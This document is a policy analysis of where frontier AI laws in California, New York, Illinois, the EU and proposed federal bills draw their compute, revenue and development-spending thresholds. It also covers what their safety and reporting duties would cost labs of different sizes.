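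A large frontier developer (one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million) must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This document explains how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year and, every three months, send the state a summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation only from large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have duties under the law.

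The first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models and applied only to models that cost at least $100 million in compute. According to Maldonado, amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions to match California's wording. The cost floor would have exempted cheap training runs as compute prices fell, and the distillation clause would have covered some capable models below the compute threshold.

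New York's law still differs from California's in several ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and exempts universities' academic research. Large developers must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the programme's running costs. A company that fails to register owes the unpaid costs plus $1,000 a day, which is a small amount for a firm with $500 million in revenue.

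Illinois also requires large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft. The Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* listed it among the enacted laws that October.

### The EU's presumption

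The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model above this threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This should become easier for an older model as newer ones overtake it, whereas under the state laws a model above 10^26 FLOP stays covered however outdated it becomes.

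The EU has no revenue test for these duties, so a small company that exceeds the threshold and can't rebut the presumption has the same main duties as Google. The table compares the laws with the July 2026 introduced version of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that sets out its thresholds in the most detail.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
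| California, New York and Illinois: all frontier developers | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Publish transparency reports, report critical incidents |
| California, New York and Illinois: large developers | Same, with revenue above $500 million a year | Also publish and follow a safety framework; register (New York and Illinois); undergo audits (Illinois) |
| FRONTIER Act: all frontier developers | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Publish transparency reports, report critical incidents |
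| FRONTIER Act: large developers | Same, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act: very large developers | Same, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether safety practices are adequate |

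### The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It used the states' thresholds for large developers but also exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less from all frontier duties. It would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, and more than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing that provision.

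In July the two representatives introduced the frontier part as the FRONTIER Act. They dropped the revenue floor for basic duties, so a company with no sales would still have to publish transparency reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, both higher tiers count the revenue and AI development spending of the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. A company therefore passes the first revenue threshold if it averages about $17 million a year.

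The top two tiers differ in what an outsider checks. An auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own framework. For a very large developer, a licensed "independent verification organisation" also judges whether the framework and the developer's practices reduce catastrophic risk enough. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the audit to a professor glancing at an essay to see whether the student finished it, and the verification to judging the essay's arguments.

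The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model, regardless of the developer's size, after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

The revenue and spending tests sort companies differently from California's revenue test. Suppose each company in the next table has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and its annual revenue has not changed over the past three years.

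| Company | Revenue a year | AI development spending over three years | California | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research start-up | None | $12 billion | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Young AI lab | $100 million | $2 billion | Basic duties | Large |
| Software company | $600 million | $800 million | Large | Basic duties |
| Leading AI lab | $4 billion | $15 billion | Large | Very large |

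King considers the first row a loophole and would put a company in the top tier if it passed either test. Under his version, the research start-up would need a licensed verifier despite having no sales.

### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the level in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

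Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At the rental prices above, a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most AI start-ups build on other companies' models instead of training their own at that scale. How much harm the lower threshold would do also depends on which duties apply to small developers.

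Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The draft would also override the state frontier laws without letting the department set safety standards. Hashim credits the draft with stronger rules on company security and automated AI research.

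Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the provision on state laws, which addressed the safety advocates' objection but not Sacks's. Defenders of a 10^25 threshold can point to the EU, which already uses it, and to capable models that fall below 10^26, such as DeepSeek's. But the EU lets developers rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, so a bill that copied only the number would cover more harmless models.

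### The bills of late 2026

The next proposals were stronger. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, with Maloy as its only Republican backer. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three:

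| Bill | Main powers and duties |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations assess developers, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, models must meet federal safety standards, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

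All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body, limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities. Most of that bill's measures would start after 18 months.

The bills are harder to compare on thresholds than on powers. Hashim and colleagues' comparison contains no compute, revenue or spending thresholds. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), has none either and refers only to "frontier models" and "frontier labs". FRONTIER's July tiers are therefore the best guide to whom a federal law might cover, although the revision may have changed them.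 Where the threshold is set matters more in these bills because a company just above it might need a licence or resident inspectors, not only a published report.

### Which companies the lines cover

So far, few companies have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier. Scott Franklin, one of FRONTIER's original cosponsors, similarly said the bill covers only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

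Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate which of them have exceeded the compute threshold. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to exceed it, in February 2025. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have very probably exceeded it too. All four earn enough to count as large developers under California's law, and they would almost certainly be in FRONTIER's top tier. xAI has earned much less from its models, so its tier depends on whether Elon Musk's other companies count as affiliates.

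The middle tier would cover companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development but fall short of one of the top tier's two tests. These would most likely be start-ups that have raised billions and begun to sell a product. The bottom tier would mostly consist of research companies with little or no revenue, however much they spend. It should eventually be clearer whom New York's law covers, because the law requires regulators to publish a list of the large developers that have registered.

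DeepSeek's latest models, which the Carnegie Endowment put below California's line, are outside the state laws. Some of them may still exceed the EU's.

The number of covered models will grow quickly if the thresholds stay where they are. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the total would almost double every year. The number of companies should grow more slowly, since each usually trains several models. If each had trained five, 200 models would mean 40 companies. The EU's threshold must cover at least as many models because it is lower, at 10^25.

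### How a fixed line reaches smaller firms

A fixed compute threshold can cover more firms over time, even if no firm's budget grows, if the price of compute falls. At a decline of 30% a year, a training run of 10^26 operations that costs $111 million now would cost about $38 million in three years.

| Training run | Cost now | In two years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $111 million | $54 million | $19 million |
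| 10^25 FLOP | $11 million | $5.4 million | $1.9 million |

A company with $20 million to spend on training could not come close to 10^26 operations today but could reach that threshold in five years. A fixed compliance cost of $500,000 a year would then be 2.7% of the cost of a 10^26 run, up from about 0.5% today.

Over five years, the cost of crossing the compute threshold would fall by 83%, so a rule meant to identify a few very large developers would reach ordinary start-ups. With inflation of 3% a year, the $500 million revenue threshold for heavier duties would fall by only 14% in real terms, to about $430 million in today's money. Most of the newly covered firms would therefore face only the basic duties in the state laws.

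Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If developers need half as much compute each year for the same capability, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, so an equally capable model would fall below the threshold. A regulator might therefore need to raise the threshold to exempt harmless models or lower it to cover dangerous ones.

### Who may move each line

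The European Commission has the most freedom to decide which models its rules cover. It can change the threshold without a new law, and the AI Act requires it to take account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. It can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing a systemic risk if the model is as capable as those above the threshold.

In California, only the legislature can change the figures. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and recommends updates. New York's regulators can write rules on how the RAISE Act works, but it is less clear whether they can change the 10^26 figure.

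Under the July version of FRONTIER, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule but could not lower them. That would protect start-ups as compute gets cheaper, but the Under Secretary would have no way to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold. King wants Congress to allow the compute threshold to be lowered as well as raised, and to let the law also cover models that score high on benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department.

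## Setting thresholds for frontier AI

A regulator who can move a threshold still needs to know what the duties above it cost, and whether evidence from factories, listed companies and app developers applies to AI labs. Companies have had little time to record their costs. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. Most published figures are forecasts, often from people who favour or oppose the rules.

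### What frontier duties might cost

Before California's legislators voted on SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated that the state's Department of Justice would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, but it gave no figure for developers' costs. The bill's sponsors argued that large developers would pay little because the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). The office of Senator Wiener, the bill's author, named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had already promised to test their models and set up safety protocols.

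If the sponsors are right, the law costs those four companies little more than the work of publishing what they already do. But a new lab with no testing team has to pay for the testing as well, so by the same reasoning the law burdens newcomers more.

In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies with the largest AI models or computing clusters report to it every quarter, and it estimated what this would cost them. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (American Enterprise Institute), gives the official figure as 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. For 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about $67,000 at $200 an hour. Trade groups said the estimate was far too low. The head of a crypto-payments company guessed $570,000 to $815,500 a year, though her company was unlikely to train such a model.

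Official estimates of paperwork are often too low or too high. Rinehart cites a GAO review of 200 estimates that found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

Rinehart instead asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a covered company, and they estimated that the federal rule would take 280, 1,140 and 380 hours in the first year. His *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) used a similar method on an early version of the RAISE Act and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year (up to $562,000 at $200 an hour) and 280 to 1,600 a year after that. He thinks the results suggest that officials underestimate costs, but they are weak evidence because the chatbots had no records of what any company spent and their estimates for the federal rule differed by a factor of four.

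His figures on California's privacy rules are more useful for comparing firms of different sizes. Officials priced the 120 hours needed for a risk assessment at an in-house wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 in total. A small business that hires a consultant at $148 an hour pays $17,760 for the same work.

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, gives a more detailed estimate for the EU, based on a draft of the AI Act that was stricter on general-purpose models than the other versions then under negotiation. It assumes that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months to test each model, an outside evaluation (which the model fails the first time), and €360,000 of documentation and quality management. The compliance costs below are the sums of the estimate's three components.

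| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1.99 billion | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The investment grows 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost grows by only 72%. Fitting C = A·s^b to these figures gives b of about 0.15, compared with the 0.50 that Slemrod and Venkatesh found for income tax, so the burden falls much faster with size. But this result follows from The Future Society's assumptions that paperwork costs the same for every model and that tests take only a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute.

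The percentages also depend on what counts as investment. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, counted the full price of buying the chips. A company that rents them pays about $11 million for a 10^25 FLOP run at today's prices, and compliance would cost roughly a tenth of that.

Critics of the EU's law cite much higher figures. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats an estimate that compliance could take up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. That estimate dates from 2021, before the EU added its rules for the most capable general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover frontier duties. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) gives one reason estimates from that time differed. The analyst Ben Mueller counted the cost of a quality management system, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. European Commission staff left it out because most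 companies making AI systems already had one. As with SB 53, the disagreement is over work that established companies already do but new ones don't.

Estimates in hours and euros also leave out some of the burden on a very small team. Guido Appenzeller, an investor at a16z, describes AI start-ups with seven people, most with computer science doctorates and none with a background in law, that spend much of their funding on training models. He says that writing an impact report would slow them down substantially. He stands to gain from lighter rules, but his point is plausible because a team that small can't write a long report without taking people off model development.

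### A $5 million example

Suppose frontier duties cost every developer $5 million a year, whatever its size. That is several times the estimates above and would pay for 20 staff at $250,000 each. The table compares three hypothetical labs.

| Lab | Revenue a year | Development spending a year | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | $50 million | $333 million ($1 billion over three years) | 10% | 1.5% |
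| Growing | $500 million | $1 billion | 1% | 0.5% |
| Leading | $5 billion | $3.3 billion | 0.1% | 0.15% |

The burden is regressive on both measures, but the young lab's cost looks crippling as a share of revenue and modest as a share of spending. Spending is the better guide because investors fund the lab, so the rule reduces its development budget by 1.5%. The lab might train a slightly smaller model, but it wouldn't close. A small manufacturer with a 10% burden has no such funding.

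Compliance costs as a share of spending can still understate the burden on small firms. If the young lab has 40 employees, hiring 20 compliance staff would change the company far more than a 1.5% budget cut suggests. A start-up that spends only $20 million a year would lose a quarter of its budget. Such start-ups need protection most, and for now the 10^26 FLOP threshold protects them because they can't afford a training run that large.

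As with the pathogen laboratory, whether the rule is worth applying to a lab depends on the harm it prevents, which is a separate question from whether the lab can pay. Spending $5 million a year is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 2,000. Ability to pay still matters because a heavy burden can shut out competitors, and competition also has value.

### Revenue, compute or development spending

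Appenzeller and Perault want lawmakers to use revenue because they think measures of development can't tell small companies from large ones. The cost of a building shows roughly how big the builder is, but several companies may contribute to one AI model. One might do the initial training, another fine-tune the result, and a third add reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to scores on its outputs.

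Their best example is a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on examples of reasoning from a larger system. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while the research behind it and the models it used cost closer to $1 billion. Depending on the accounting rules, the cost counted toward a threshold could be almost any figure in that range. They also estimate that up to 90% of a model's cost is spent on experiments and failed attempts before the final run. A start-up that spends $11 million on its final run may therefore have spent $110 million in total, which would put it over a $100 million threshold if the law counts all of that spending.

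A revenue threshold avoids these problems, and a company with high sales can usually afford lawyers. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's lawmakers replaced a cost threshold with a revenue threshold when they amended the act.

But revenue is a poor indicator of risk before a product goes on sale. A lab could build a dangerous model, use it internally and earn nothing from it. A high revenue threshold would also exempt some very capable developers. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold, which would exempt every lab in the table above. Revenue isn't a reliable sign of a company's size either, since a16z knows of a company with few employees that reached sales of $500 million a year after about 15 months.

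Transformer defends training compute as a filter for deciding which models need testing. Developers would run dangerous-capability tests on every model above the threshold, and regulators would restrict only the models that the tests showed to be dangerous. If a generation of models turned out to be harmless, regulators could raise the threshold. A threshold based on the number of users may catch a dangerous model too late, because that number is known only after release.

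This works only if training compute remains a good guide to capability. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and called 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point", but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took far less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

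Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies by their research and development spending. A company that spends $1 billion a year can afford compliance staff, and the list of such companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. Their approach would also cover risks that no single model creates, such as a lab running hundreds of small models together as one system, or combining a capable model with a weaker one that can explain how to make biological weapons.

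They reject the more direct option of regulating any model with dangerous capabilities, because a lab could then avoid the law by not testing for those capabilities. That is a good argument against relying on developers' own findings, but it is weaker if someone else does the testing.

The three measures have different strengths:

| Test | Training compute | Revenue | Development spending |
|---|---|---|---|
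| Tracks risk | Fairly well for models trained from scratch, poorly for distilled ones | Poorly, especially before release | Fairly well for leading labs, poorly for cheap copies of their models |
| Tracks ability to pay | Well today, less well as chips get cheaper | Well for established companies, poorly for young labs | Well, apart from shortages of staff |
| Easy to measure | Possible before training, but with disputes over what to count | Easiest, since companies already keep accounts | Hard in a company with many other products |
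| Hard to game | Weakest, since developers choose how to train | Fairly strong if the law counts affiliates | Moderate, since companies can relabel research as something else |

Compute is best for deciding which models need attention, and spending is best for deciding which companies can pay for expensive duties. Revenue is the easiest to check, so it could serve as a fallback for companies whose spending is hard to separate.

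### Distillation, inference and affiliates

Compute thresholds are easy to game because several techniques produce a capable model with less training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much compute they save:

- Distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can cut training compute by up to about ten times.
- Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again saves 20–76%. A model that would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP from scratch could then come in at 9.6 × 10^25, just under the American threshold.
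- Developers can also use more compute for inference, which means running the finished model. Using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount on each answer usually makes up for about 100 times less training. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26.

Heavy inference is too expensive for a popular chatbot, but someone planning a single attack may need only a few answers.

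Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators account for these savings when they apply the threshold. Under their upper estimate for distillation, a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^26. This would cover more of the models that matter, but because the training run costs only about $22 million, it would also cover companies that the 10^26 threshold was meant to exempt.

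In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting everything the developer itself spends on a model, including failed versions and the training of any "teacher" model used for distillation. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the cost of the teacher.

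When measuring a developer's work against the threshold, Casper and colleagues would exclude open models that it downloads for free from someone else, partly because the cost of those models may be unknown. This addresses a worry of Appenzeller and Perault, since a start-up that improves an open model would count only its own work. The drawback is that a little extra training on a very capable open model could produce a dangerous one that the law doesn't cover. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave the solution to regulators. They would also exclude work done purely for safety, so that a lab near the threshold has no reason to cut back on testing.

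Companies could also split a project between several legal entities. California's revenue test already counts affiliates, but two independent companies can cooperate without either controlling the other. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as one developer. They would also include anything the same developer had released openly in, for example, the previous six months, so that a lab couldn't release a half-finished model and then restart the count.

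They recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the rules. A lab can lower its compute by paying people to write training data, which is expensive, or lower its costs by generating data with a model, which takes a lot of compute. Doing both at once is much harder. The strictest duties in the American laws apply only to companies that exceed every threshold, so a lab can avoid them by staying below any one.

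Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that any definition of training compute will hold for long. Regulators would have to decide whether to count the compute used in a failed run that restarts halfway, or by a model that keeps learning after release. If a model above the threshold designs a more efficient successor that falls below the threshold, they would also have to decide whether the same duties apply to the successor. If states answer these questions differently, a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

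### Which older evidence applies

The closest match to a frontier safety audit is the audit required by section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because in both cases an outsider checks whether a company follows its own procedures. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in the United States to require safety audits of large AI developers. The evidence from 404(b) audits suggests that larger developers will pay more in total but less relative to their size, and that costs will be highest in the first years. Defenders of 404(b) audits attribute their high early cost partly to a shortage of auditors.

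A shortage of assessors is likely to be worse for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a proposed framework for frontier AI relies on private assessors who would have to set up from scratch to serve roughly five labs. If a new assessor needs $20 million for staff and equipment and has five clients, each must contribute $4 million before paying for any assessments. The institute suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. It would also spread the fixed cost over taxpayers instead of the labs.

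The record of financial audits is also a reason for caution about the benefits of AI audits. Most companies that had to correct their accounts had first received a favourable opinion on their controls. An AI audit that only checks whether a lab followed its framework could similarly miss a dangerous model.

Some safety controls are more like pollution equipment in that their cost rises with use. A filter that screens every request for signs of misuse, for example, costs little for a small lab with few customers. But protecting a model from theft costs roughly the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Pollution rules were a light burden for small factories largely because the law exempted them or inspectors rarely visited. There are so few frontier labs that inspectors are unlikely to overlook a small one, so small labs will probably bear the full fixed cost unless the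 law exempts them.

The GDPR evidence applies only in part, because many of the missing apps came from hobbyists, who will not train 10^26 FLOP models. The venture capital studies are more relevant, because young labs depend on investors. A $5 million compliance bill would hardly matter to someone investing $1 billion, but the threat of a regulator blocking a release might. If the European pattern holds, any drop in investment would be largest at first, while investors don't know how regulators will use their powers.

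Research on firms that avoid thresholds applies differently to revenue thresholds and compute thresholds. With a 20% profit margin, a company just below $500 million in revenue needs another $25 million in sales to make up for a $5 million compliance cost. If its revenue doubles every year, that takes less than a month. Few fast-growing labs would hold back sales to avoid that cost, although a slow-growing one might.

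Avoiding a compute threshold requires a much smaller sacrifice. A lab that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and lose almost nothing. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that such labs would release less reliable models. That seems unlikely for a 6% cut in compute, but a lab that would otherwise have trained with several times the threshold would lose much more. A cluster of models just below 10^26 wouldn't prove that the rules are burdensome, because even a small compliance cost would be reason enough to train with slightly less compute.

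### Matching duties to thresholds

Since no single measure tracks both risk and ability to pay, lawmakers can attach different duties to different lines:

| Duty | How its cost behaves | Suitable line |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Low unless something goes wrong | Compute |
| Test for dangerous capabilities, protect the model from theft | Largely fixed for each model | Compute, plus any model that tests show to be dangerous |
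| Publish a safety framework, pay for audits | Largely fixed for each company | Development spending |
| Screen users' requests | Grows with use | Compute, with no size exemption |

SB 53 already follows part of this plan by giving every frontier developer the cheaper duties. But it uses revenue to decide who must write a safety framework, so a lab with $12 billion to spend but no sales doesn't have to write one. New York's version also makes clear that companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That exempts most AI start-ups without the need for a size threshold.

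Compute thresholds also need to change as chips get faster. Appenzeller calls any fixed number a "time bomb". Nvidia's H100 chip can do about four quadrillion operations a second, so one chip would need about 790 years to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. He says chips became 1,000 times faster over the past decade. If that happened again, one chip could reach the threshold in about ten months.

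Indexing the threshold to technology would not by itself fix this, because legislators would have to choose what to hold constant. Under the price and efficiency trends in the earlier examples, holding the price of a covered run constant would raise the threshold to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP after two years, while holding its capability constant would lower the threshold to 2.5 × 10^25, about one-eighth as high.

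A spending threshold could account for firms' ability to pay and rise with inflation, so that the compute threshold could be set according to risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update compute thresholds and use them alongside other measures. Casper and colleagues suggest reviews every three or six months, which is much faster than legislatures usually act.

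Grace periods can spread the set-up cost. In Illinois, disclosure and whistleblower duties start in January 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 to meet the framework and audit requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A test based on the previous year's revenue also delays the duties for each growing company. Suppose a lab's sales climb steadily from zero to a rate of $500 million a year over 15 months and keep rising at the same pace. Its revenue over the preceding twelve months would first reach $500 million at month 21. Depending on when in the calendar year it launched, the heavier duties would begin between month 21 and month 33.

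That is long enough for a lab to release several models. A delay makes sense for paperwork and audits, which take time to organise. It makes much less sense for security and incident reports, because a theft could happen while the lab is still growing.

### Rules that wait for automation

AI may reduce the cost of compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI agents to take over much of the work that frontier laws require, such as testing models, writing transparency reports and tracking changes in the law. Some frontier developers already use models to search other models for weaknesses. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that human staff will never keep up with the speed and scale of future systems, whatever the budget.

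O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting certain models without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in compute to train and raise an untrained person's chance of making a pathogen by 50%. Expert testing for this ability is manageable for a large lab but could be prohibitive for a small one. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found an automated test that:

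- wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- costs at most $10,000 per model
- is available to every covered company on fair terms
- gives a summary that people can check.

Suppose developers run this test on 1,000 models, five of which are dangerous. The test would wrongly flag about ten harmless models and would have a 5% chance of missing at least one of the dangerous models. The total cost would be at most $10 million.

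The trigger appeals to small firms because it caps the cost for every firm, while a size threshold only determines which firms pay it. If automation cut the $5 million in the earlier example by 80%, the young lab's burden would fall from 10% of revenue to 2%. The remaining cost would come from work that software can't do, such as guarding a data centre or running tests that require people. Automation also can't shorten a mandatory wait, such as a six-month ban on releasing a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

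O'Keefe and Frazier admit that such a law might come too late, because a model that can help make a pathogen could arrive before the software that detects it. They also warn that someone could use an automated test as a training signal to build a more dangerous model.

Another weakness is that companies waiting for a rule to apply have little reason to build the tool that would trigger it. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the trigger to attract developers who want to sell the tool, but they would have no guaranteed customers until the tool existed. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the rule to the largest labs immediately and to smaller ones only when the tool is ready. The largest labs would then want the tool because it would lower their compliance costs, and small labs could buy it once it met the standard.

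### When a small lab has a dangerous model

One objection to any exemption for small labs is that one of them may have a dangerous model. Distillation and the spread of capable open models that anyone can modify make this more likely. The European Commission accepts that some models below its compute threshold may pose systemic risks, for example because many people use them or other software extends what they can do.

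Investors reply that strict American rules wouldn't stop this, because people with bad intentions can download capable models from abroad. That is a fair objection to licensing every developer, but a weaker one to rules on security and testing. A new model from an American lab could be more dangerous than anything available for download, so protecting it from theft would still have some value.

A law could exempt small labs from paperwork while letting a regulator test any model and impose security duties on labs whose models are dangerous. The regulator would still have to find the right models to test. It could look for unusually strong results on public benchmarks, and whistleblowers could report models that a lab has kept private. Because the regulator would do the testing, a lab couldn't avoid the security duties by choosing not to look for dangerous abilities.

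Governments, rather than labs, could pay for the tests. The Future Society estimated that an outside evaluation costs about €101,000 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. At that price, a government could test 100 models a year for about €10 million. Tests for biological or cyber capabilities may cost much more, but at ten times the price, the total would still be about €100 million, roughly the cost of one 10^26 FLOP training run.

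The harder part is giving the regulator enough staff and authority to act on the results. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. But the center couldn't block a release, and developers could release their models if the center missed its deadline. A small lab could release a dangerous model before it was evaluated because the testers were busy with larger companies.
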